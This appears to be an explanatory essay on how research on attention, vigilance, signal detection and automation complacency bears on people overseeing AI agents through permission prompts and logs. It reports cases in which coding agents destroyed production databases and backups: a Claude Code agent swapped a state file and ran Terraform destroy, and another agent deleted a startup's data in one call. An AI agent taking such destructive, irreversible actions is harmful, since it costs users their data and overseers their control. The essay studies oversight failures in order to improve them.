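# How research on attention, situation awareness, mental models and theory of mind informs the design of human-AI interaction

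## What designers of AI systems take from cognitive psychology

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of how people perceive, attend, remember and reason. Human-AI interaction is the field that designs and tests the ways people work with AI systems, including what appears on the screen, when a system pauses for a person's input, and how that person can step in. Designers borrowed from psychology long before chatbots, when they worked on autopilots, radar sets and power plants. Designers of AI systems now turn to it with three questions: how much a system should show of what it is doing and why, how a person who no longer does the work can keep oversight of it, and how users learn what the system cannot do.

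Research on attention grew out of the question of how a listener in a crowded room can follow one voice and afterwards report almost nothing of the others. In 1958, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent gave the first full theory. He argued that the senses deliver more than the mind can process, so a filter passes some of it on and holds back the rest. Psychologists call this selective attention. It matters when designers decide how much an AI system should show, because users will take in only part of a full screen. Related experiments on vigilance, the watch for rare signals, are relevant to how people oversee AI systems.

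Situation awareness came out of aviation, where researchers studied how pilots keep track of a situation that changes by the second. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined it in 1988 as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Designers cite this theory most readily on oversight. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, extends it to cover the AI, so that the person has to track the AI's status, its likely performance and the information it has, as well as the task.

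The idea of a mental model goes back to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 tried to explain how thought can predict events. He proposed that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. Designers use the term to mean a user's internal representation of how a system works. The concept is relevant to how users learn a system's limits, including its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong.

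Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Developmental psychologists then studied it with the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Theory of mind affects the limits users expect of an AI, since a user who assumes the AI knows something will not think to mention it. It also affects what a system should show, because that depends on what the user already knows. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, already held that an intelligent assisting computer needs a model of its operator's decision style and preferences.

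### A developer, an agent and a database

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to move a company's customer database to a new cloud service. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal someone has set, for example by running commands or sending messages. This one copies tables, runs checks and removes leftovers largely by itself. Before some actions, it shows a permission prompt, a request for approval of that one action. The developer is the overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes.

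The developer must notice that the thirty-first prompt is a request to delete a table, after thirty requests to copy one. They must also keep track of which of the two databases is currently serving customers. When a step fails, they must predict whether the agent will stop, try again or try a different approach. They must also infer how the agent has interpreted "remove the duplicates", and whether it has any information that distinguishes live data from a test copy.

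A very similar migration went wrong on 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the setup that already ran Grigorev's course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started creating everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, knew that it made no sense, and stopped the run.

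Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and meanwhile copied over an archive from the old computer. He did not notice the second error, when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that was a cleaner way to remove things Terraform had made. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, with two and a half years of student work, and its automated snapshots. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later from a copy that he could not see in his account.

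This is one man's account, written afterwards, and hindsight makes the decisive moment look clearer than it was. Still, it shows four distinct failures. He missed an event (the unpacking), lost track of a state (which file was in use), expected the command to remove less than it did, and assumed that he and the agent had the same idea of what the duplicates were. His early catch is as instructive, because he made it by comparing the screen with what he knew of his infrastructure.

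Psychology does not cover every such loss, because sometimes the system gives an overseer no prompt to attend to. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the startup PocketOS's live database and its backups in a single call. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company's interface carried out the deletion without any confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data.

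### Supervisory control

Decades before AI agents existed, engineers used the term "supervisory control" for the position a developer working with them is now in, where a person sets goals and monitors while a machine acts. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. Sheridan and Hennessy had aircraft, ships, power plants and factory robots in mind. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing door.

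They break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps, which fits the migration well. The developer plans what will move and in what order, instructs the agent, monitors its progress with small corrections, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Monitoring and correcting take moments, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the plan only slowly. Grigorev's learning came after the loss, and he now reviews every plan by hand and runs the commands himself.

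A supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system that acts partly by itself. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore recommend that the system give all the information appropriate to a particular decision, "but no more", in the most understandable form. It should also draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least set out their likely results. This early standard for how much to show is hard to meet because someone has to know in advance which decision the supervisor will face.

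Working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, limits how much a person can keep track of when supervising an AI agent. George Miller estimated its span at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the figure to about four when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what someone approving an agent's actions has to keep in mind: its goals, its current state, its earlier actions, the rest of its plan, and the harm that the next step might do. The entries on this list can't be compared directly with Miller's and Cowan's figures, because an experienced developer may remember a whole plan as one item, while a newcomer cannot. Current interfaces leave users to remember most of this information themselves.

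### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels between

Policy documents usually describe oversight as a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output or making decisions. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several fields. In aviation the person is there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply data for further training. A user who clicks "approve" on a coding agent may be doing all three at once.

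A human on the loop is less directly involved than a human in the loop. The National Academies use the term for operations too fast or too voluminous for manual control, where nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. For example, a developer who answers an agent's prompts is in the loop, but one who lets the agent run overnight and reads the log the next morning is on the loop.

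Researchers have ranked the ways of dividing work between a person and a machine as levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, has ten levels. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is essentially how a permission prompt works. At the sixth, the person has only a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at the tenth, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

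A machine may do one part of a job alone and another part hardly at all, which a single scale of automation can't show. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four types of function (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level of automation. A cautious company could let its AI agent inspect the database freely and still require approval for every change. They also insisted that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A developer who lets an agent write commands, for example, now has to check them.

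For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after the role that remains for the user. In the migration the roles would look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the migration, and calls on the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the steps with the agent and can take over any of them |
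| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and answers questions while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and answers permission prompts |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Products already leave part of that decision to users. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code lets users set which actions need permission, and some programmers choose fewer checks to save time. For the level at which the user approves the agent's actions, Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approval from becoming rubber-stamping and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Mitchell and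 colleagues object that such scales describe the user's changing role but miss the mental work that each change demands.

The same label can also mean different things on different scales, so a label or level number means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of current definitions and measures, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI. Feng and colleagues use the same word for level 3, where it refers to the user.

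### Reliance, too much and too little

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good results, while reliance is a behavior. People can rely on an AI without trusting it much because doing so saves time or effort. For example, a developer with real doubts about an agent may still approve its last request late at night in order to get to bed. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also include handing over a task that one should have kept. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring help that would have been right.

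An operator's beliefs about a machine affect their behaviour more than the machine's actual quality does. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators who do not trust a system spend extra time checking it and beyond some point prefer to do the job themselves. They expected novices to be wary of a new system, but cited a 1982 study in which relative novices chose a computer's help despite readily available evidence that they were better and faster without it.

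Experimenters usually measure reliance by having a person answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. For numerical estimates there is a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight doesn't show whether the person was right to rely on the advice. To judge that, researchers need to measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they keep to their own judgement when it is wrong. A developer who approves every prompt from the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

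### From stable machines to language models

Most of the classic experiments used narrow, stable automation. An alarm monitored one quantity, or an aid recommended one of two options, and the experimenter knew the correct answer. A language model takes almost any request, may answer the same request differently on another day, and replies in fluent prose. Ibrahim and colleagues show where the older measures fail for such a system. A long exchange has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and the model may already have shaped how the user frames the problem. A reply can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. A conversation about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to score against.

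AI agents are making human oversight even harder, according to Mitchell and colleagues. People first checked a single prediction or risk score, then open-ended text or code from a chatbot, and now a stream of actions that an agent produces faster than anyone can review. Direct evidence of harm is still limited. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the documented harms from overreliance on language models are often isolated cases, partly because researchers lack valid ways to measure overreliance.

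Some of the older findings transfer better than others. Findings about people alone, such as the small size of working memory, should hold whatever machine the person is watching. Those about how people and machines work together are less likely to hold, because how often an operator misses a failure depends on how often the machine fails and what its failures look like, and an agent that writes its own commands can fail in many more ways than an autopilot.

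## Selective attention: what users notice and when an AI should interrupt them

What users notice on a screen depends on its layout, what they have learned to expect from earlier screens, and what else they are doing. Psychologists have modelled all three factors, mostly in studies of pilots and drivers. Designers can use these models to decide where to put important information and when an agent should stop and ask the user.

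### Where people look

Christopher Wickens, an American engineering psychologist, developed the SEEV model with colleagues to predict how pilots divide their gaze among instruments. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly an area of the display stands out, through colour, size or movement. Effort is the work of getting to it, such as turning the head or opening a menu. Expectancy is how often the viewer expects new information there, and value is how much that information matters to the task. In its common form the model is a weighted sum:

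P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the relative likelihood that the viewer looks next at area A. The capital letters are the area's ratings on the four properties, and the small letters are weights for how much each property counts. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, because an area that changes constantly but never matters deserves no attention.

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates operators at work, to guide where the simulated operator looks. In *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017) recommend using such models to narrow down possible workspace layouts. An extension called N-SEEV (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) predicts how many eye movements a person makes before looking at a signal that has just appeared. A designer could use it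 to estimate how long someone reading elsewhere on the screen will take to see a new warning.

Suppose the developer moving a customer database with an agent has four things on the screen. The ratings below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 3. Every weight is 1.

| Area of the screen | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks | Share on expectancy and value alone |
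|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling log of the agent's steps | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 39% | 25% |
| Permission prompt with its button | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 44% | 31% |
| Small line naming the live database | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11% | 19% |
| Folded list of tables to be deleted | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6% | 25% |

An ideal viewer, guided only by expectancy and value, would give the folded list a quarter of their looks. Under the full formula, the list gets one look in eighteen, because it does not stand out and takes a click to open. If the designer unfolds the list and makes it as prominent as the scrolling log was, its share rises to a third.

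Expectancy also changes with experience. After thirty requests to copy a table, the developer expects the thirty-first to say the same thing. The prompt still draws the developer's eye, but they may not notice that it now says "delete".

### Why a text stream competes with reading code

Many coding agents write a running commentary while the developer reads code in the next window. Multiple resource theory, also Wickens's work, explains why this is hard. It holds that two tasks interfere more when they need the same mental resources. The version in Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) sorts those resources along four dimensions:

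- the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding)
- the code (verbal or spatial)
- the sense (sight or hearing)
- within sight, the channel (focal or ambient).

People use focal vision to read text and recognise symbols. They use ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field, for orientation and movement, so a driver can keep in lane while reading a sign. Modellers predict how much two tasks will interfere by adding up how demanding each task is and how many of these resources the tasks share.

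Reading an agent's commentary and reading code overlap on all four dimensions, as both require thought, are largely verbal and need focal vision. The developer therefore has to alternate between them, and reads whatever the agent writes in the meantime late or not at all. Spoken commentary would free the eyes but still compete for verbal thought, so it would help less than it might seem to. A coloured band at the edge of the screen that changes when the agent modifies a live system would compete much less with reading code. It can convey very little information, though, so its purpose is to signal when the developer should read the commentary.

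### Looking at something without noticing it

SEEV predicts where the eyes go, but people can look straight at an object and fail to notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the object is in plain view but unexpected, and the person's attention is on another task. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested it in 2013 on radiologists, who search images for a living. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules on average. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

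Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. They had the images containing it in view for 5.8 seconds on average, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The gorilla was dark, whereas nodules appear bright, so searching for bright spots probably made the radiologists less likely to notice it.

Similarly, a developer scanning a long agent log for failed tests may miss a warning that a state file was replaced, even when the warning is large and their eyes rest on it. Designers therefore cannot assume that users have taken in everything on the screen, and a record showing that someone scrolled past a warning is poor evidence that they knew of it. It is safer to put the warning where the user has to make a decision, such as in the permission prompt, and to word it in terms of that decision ("this deletes the live database").

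The study is a limited guide to warnings because a gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist who overlooks one has not failed at the task. Later researchers have used objects that do matter, such as a large breast mass, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. The review also describes a separate effect, in which noticing one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to notice others in the same image. Similarly, when Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform's database, as described earlier, he caught the agent's first error and missed the second, but a single case can't show that catching the first caused him to miss the second.

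In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, which are closer to an agent's log than scans are. One report contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A company could run a similar test with its own agent by planting a harmless but odd line in a long log and asking users afterwards what they saw.

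### What an interruption costs

If users overlook warnings in a log, the agent can instead stop and require an answer, but interruptions make people lose their place. In Detroit in 1987, the pilots of an airliner broke off their preparations for take-off to deal with a request from air traffic control. When they returned to the checklist, they missed the step of setting the flaps, and more than 100 people died in the crash.

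Even very short interruptions can cause such slips. In 2014 Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick had people carry out a fixed sequence of steps on a computer and interrupted them from time to time. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds on average doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. A permission prompt that takes three seconds to answer can therefore make users lose their place in a task, even if they answer the prompt correctly.

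Longer interruptions delay people well beyond the time they take. In 2007 Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged the work of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When employees left a task because of an alert, they spent nearly 10 minutes on what it had led them to, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. They spent some of that time on other useful things, so these figures overstate the loss. Gloria Mark and colleagues found in 2008 that people who were interrupted while answering email finished sooner than people who were not, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure.

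Iqbal and Brian Bailey found in 2008 that users were less frustrated when a system held notifications until a natural break in the task than when it delivered them immediately. An agent can wait more easily than a cockpit alarm, because it can usually pause its own work, whereas an aircraft keeps flying. The agent can save minor questions for the end of a step, or set a risky one aside and work on something else.

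A person who returns to an agent after an hour also has to recover what it was doing and why. Wickens and colleagues later extended the ideas behind SEEV from where people look on a screen to which task they do next. They proposed that busy people choose a task based on its salience, priority, difficulty and interest. If so, people will put off a dull, difficult review in favor of easier work unless the review's priority is clear.

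### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out a rule for such decisions in 1999. He thought software assistants of the time guessed badly at what users wanted, gave too little weight to the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and acted at the wrong moment. His prototype, LookOut, read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. Microsoft's project page, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes a 1998 television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrated LookOut, including its ability to decide when to start a dialogue and when best to step in.

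The rule treats the user's goal as uncertain. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G (say, scheduling a meeting), given the evidence. Let u be the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, where A means that the system acts and "not" marks the opposite:

value of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

value of not acting = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

The system should act when acting has a higher expected value than not acting. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants action and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.5 if the user wants action and 1 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants action, the expected value is p for acting and 1 − 0.5p for not acting, so the system should act when p is greater than two thirds.

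A third option is to ask the user. If asking has a value of 0.8 when the user has the goal and 0.7 when they do not, its expected value is 0.7 + 0.1p, where p is the probability that the user has the goal. The system should now do nothing when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and about 0.78, and act when p is higher. If questions become more annoying, the range in which the system should ask shrinks and can disappear.

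An agent with access to a live database raises a problem that LookOut did not have. The user has given it a goal, and the question is whether its next step is a mistake. Asking also helps only if the user spots the mistake. A simple version of the sum, offered here as an illustration, is:

gain from asking = p × h × L − c

Here p is the chance that the action is an error, h the chance that the user catches it when asked, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of interrupting. If p = 0.001, L = $5,000 and c = $0.50, asking gains $4.50 on average when the user catches every error (h = 1), but loses $0.25 when the user catches one in twenty (h = 0.05). Asking breaks even at h = 0.10. Whether a prompt is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on h, which its designer may never have measured, although experimenters can measure it by planting bad requests among good ones.

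The sum treats each prompt separately, which makes frequent asking look better than it is. With every routine prompt, the user comes to expect no problem, and h falls for the next one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions of this kind. Asking about all of them, with h at 0.05, loses 250 dollars. Suppose instead that it asks only about the 50 riskiest, which account for half of the expected errors (so p is 0.01). If the user, seeing few prompts, catches half of the mistakes among those 50, each question gains 24.50 dollars, for a total of 1,225 dollars.

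Designers can also change the other terms. A fuller explanation in the prompt may raise h, but it also raises c because it takes longer to read. A deletion that the user can undo for a month has a much smaller L and may need no prompt at all. The weak point is p, because the agent has to estimate its own chance of error and may be most confident when it has misunderstood the task. For irreversible actions, a company may reasonably require a prompt or a separate safeguard regardless of the calculation, because a policy that works well on average can still allow a single severe loss, such as the deletion of the company's only database.

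*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) applies the same thinking to agents in general. Foster argues that an agent constantly decides how much computation, money and human attention to use and how much risk to take in pursuing its goal, and that oversight should therefore involve allocating attention as well as giving commands. This makes sense when attention is the scarcest of these, as it appears to be at one company.

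### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied their own employer, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, this count includes the hours of sub-agents that a main agent starts, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes every employee works 40 hours a week. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. If autonomous agents are included, agent hours had already passed human hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. The agents' hours are running time, so the ratio does not mean that they did six times as much useful work.

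Wilmers and colleagues then estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43, which is more than a full working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, about two and a half times the 168 hours in a week.

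At that speed, 424 hours of reading covers over six million words. Nobody needs to read all of it, but an engineer who reads for ten hours a week will see about 2%. Which 2% they see depends on the screen layout, their habits and what the agents flag.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The article's summary line instead describes this as 80% of delays, a different finding, but the Korean summary also gives it as a share of session time. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and pressure to keep it moving could push people to approve things unread.

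The agents are also poor at conveying urgency. One engineer in the study compared them to children, where one who wants a juice box opened sounds just as alarmed as another with a bleeding finger. In SEEV's terms, every request has the same salience, so the engineer can't use salience to judge a request's value.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. An automatic classifier produced these shares from one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) wrongly presents the 22% of sessions as a share of employees'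 time. Some employees also use one agent to sort other agents' requests and another to review their output.

Data from one company can show that a shortage of attention on this scale is possible, and roughly what it looks like in a firm that has rebuilt its work around agents, but not how common it is. Anthropic sells the product, its staff know it unusually well, and the company tripled in size within a year. It has published totals and charts but not the underlying data. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's follow-up, *Working with AI* (2026), draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies' experiences with Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. This makes it less likely that Anthropic is a complete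 exception, but the companies are all customers, and interviews can't establish how much agent output goes unread.

The figures on hours and reading time also don't measure whether anyone missed an error. The closest evidence compares agent-written and handwritten code that the same person committed to the same directory in the same month. The Korean summary reports no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the agent's code and their own. This is somewhat reassuring, but people revert only the errors they find, and an engineer with little attention to spare may find fewer.

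### Sending reviews to people who have time for them

Most systems that choose what a person should review go by the item's risk and ignore whether the reviewer is fresh or overwhelmed. In the sum above, a busy reviewer has a lower h and a higher c, so a question worth asking when the reviewer is fresh may not be worth asking during a crisis.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system that takes both into account. Its example is a submarine technician who runs the combat control system and also watches cybersecurity alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes. Earlier researchers had estimated an operator's cognitive load from brain activity or heart rate, which requires sensors on the body. Conklin and colleagues would instead use data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels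 or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as high load.

Their system then chooses one of four responses to each alert and the AI's reasoning about it. It can handle the alert automatically and log it, show the technician only the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass the case to experts on shore if the submarine is in contact. As load rises, the system shows the technician fewer and shorter alerts.

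The danger is that the system hides the most alerts when the crew is busiest, which is also when an attack would do the most harm. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate exposure to attack separately from load. High load suppresses only low-value alerts, and high exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert whatever the load. They also require the system to keep every hidden item for later audit and to send the technician some items for review regardless, because people who see only what a machine selects may come to approve it without thinking. They have not yet tested any of this on a crew, and they present their central claim, that such data predict how well a person reviews, as a hypothesis.

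A similar system for developers could use the number of prompts waiting, the time since the last break, or how quickly the person has been approving requests. An employer could use the same data to watch its staff, and staff who know this may change how quickly they approve requests. Unlike a submarine crew's work, much of a developer's work can wait, so an agent can put off deleting a live database until morning if the reviewer is overloaded.

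## Sustained attention: why people miss rare errors by an AI

Nearly all of an agent's requests will be harmless, and the person answering has to stay alert for the rare one that isn't, even if the agent waits for a good moment to ask. Psychologists began studying this problem during the Second World War. Radar observers on British aircraft, searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard.

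The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published his clock test. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and people had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In later studies, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes.

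Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A banner telling developers to read every prompt carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Sensitivity and criterion

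A reviewer who approves a dangerous command may have failed to see the danger, or may have had a doubt and let it pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two cases. It assumes that every command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. This impression is usually stronger for dangerous commands than for safe ones, but the ranges overlap, so the reviewer has to set a threshold, called the criterion (c), and reject any command whose impression exceeds it. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the reviewer can tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

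d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, here the share of dangerous commands the reader rejects. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands they reject. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

A developer who rejects 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, where a c of 0 means they favor neither approving nor rejecting. If they grow more reluctant to reject anything, they might reject 50% of dangerous commands and 2.3% of safe ones. Their d′ is still 2, but their c has risen to 1. A lower hit rate alone therefore can't show whether a developer has become worse at spotting danger or less willing to reject commands.

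### Why detection falls

Resource theory, which the psychologist Joel Warm did much to develop, holds that watching for rare signals is hard mental work and uses up attention faster than the mind restores it. In line with this, a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell further on more demanding tasks. But Sharpe and Tyndall point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that performance can drop very early and recover after a brief break, which is harder to explain if attention has been used up.

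Other psychologists argue that performance declines because the task demands too little, so it becomes automatic and the mind wanders. This matches how a monotonous task feels but does not easily explain a decline on complex, absorbing tasks. In 2015 David Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two ideas by proposing that people have as much attention as before but gradually lose control over where it goes.

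People may also become less willing to report signals while still seeing them as well as ever. Observers tend to expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity also falls. John Swets concluded in 1977 that the criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell only in some studies, by about a fifth. See and colleagues later found a fall in sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues objected that in many modern experiments this fall could be an artefact. If people rarely raise false alarms, a stricter criterion lowers their hits but can barely lower their false alarms, so the calculated d′ drops even though their ability is unchanged. Thomson's group had people watch a stream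 of words for four-legged animals and mixed in some animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only these similar words with the real targets, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence of both changes and of a third, an increase in lapses, in which people don't respond at all. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. Lapses are especially relevant to permission prompts, because a developer can click "approve" without reading the prompt.

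### Does it happen in real jobs?

Critics of this research argue that laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem, because experienced operators can use their knowledge of the situation to compensate. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that experience, feedback and task structure affect how much performance declines over time, but maintain that the decline also occurs in real workplaces. They cite a review of studies from military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings, in which performance worsened within 5 to 15 minutes. They also conclude from the review's effect sizes that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance, but this goes too far, because the statistic used, partial eta squared, leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people.

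Older experiments with complex displays gave contradictory results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people watched three displays and got worse from the first signal onward. Vigilance research therefore gives good reason to expect that someone who only watches an agent will get worse at detecting errors, but much less basis for predicting how fast a busy developer will get worse.

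### Rare targets

Unlike the signals on Mackworth's clock, a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments pass quickly, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners can look at an image until they choose to move on. Experiments on searching such images are a closer match for permission prompts.

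In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared on 1% of trials. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

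People who expect no target stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter criterion for evidence as the main reason people miss rare targets, with little change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. In several of the studies it reviews, the effect was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, because this taught them how rare the targets were. A developer probably learns in the same way that errors are rare, each time an approved command runs without trouble.

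### When the machine is usually right

In Wolfe's experiments, people did all the detecting themselves, whereas a person overseeing an AI checks a system that is usually right and may therefore check it less. Researchers call this automation complacency when people check less than the system's error rate and the stakes warrant.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency about automation affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some people the routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.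 After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied.

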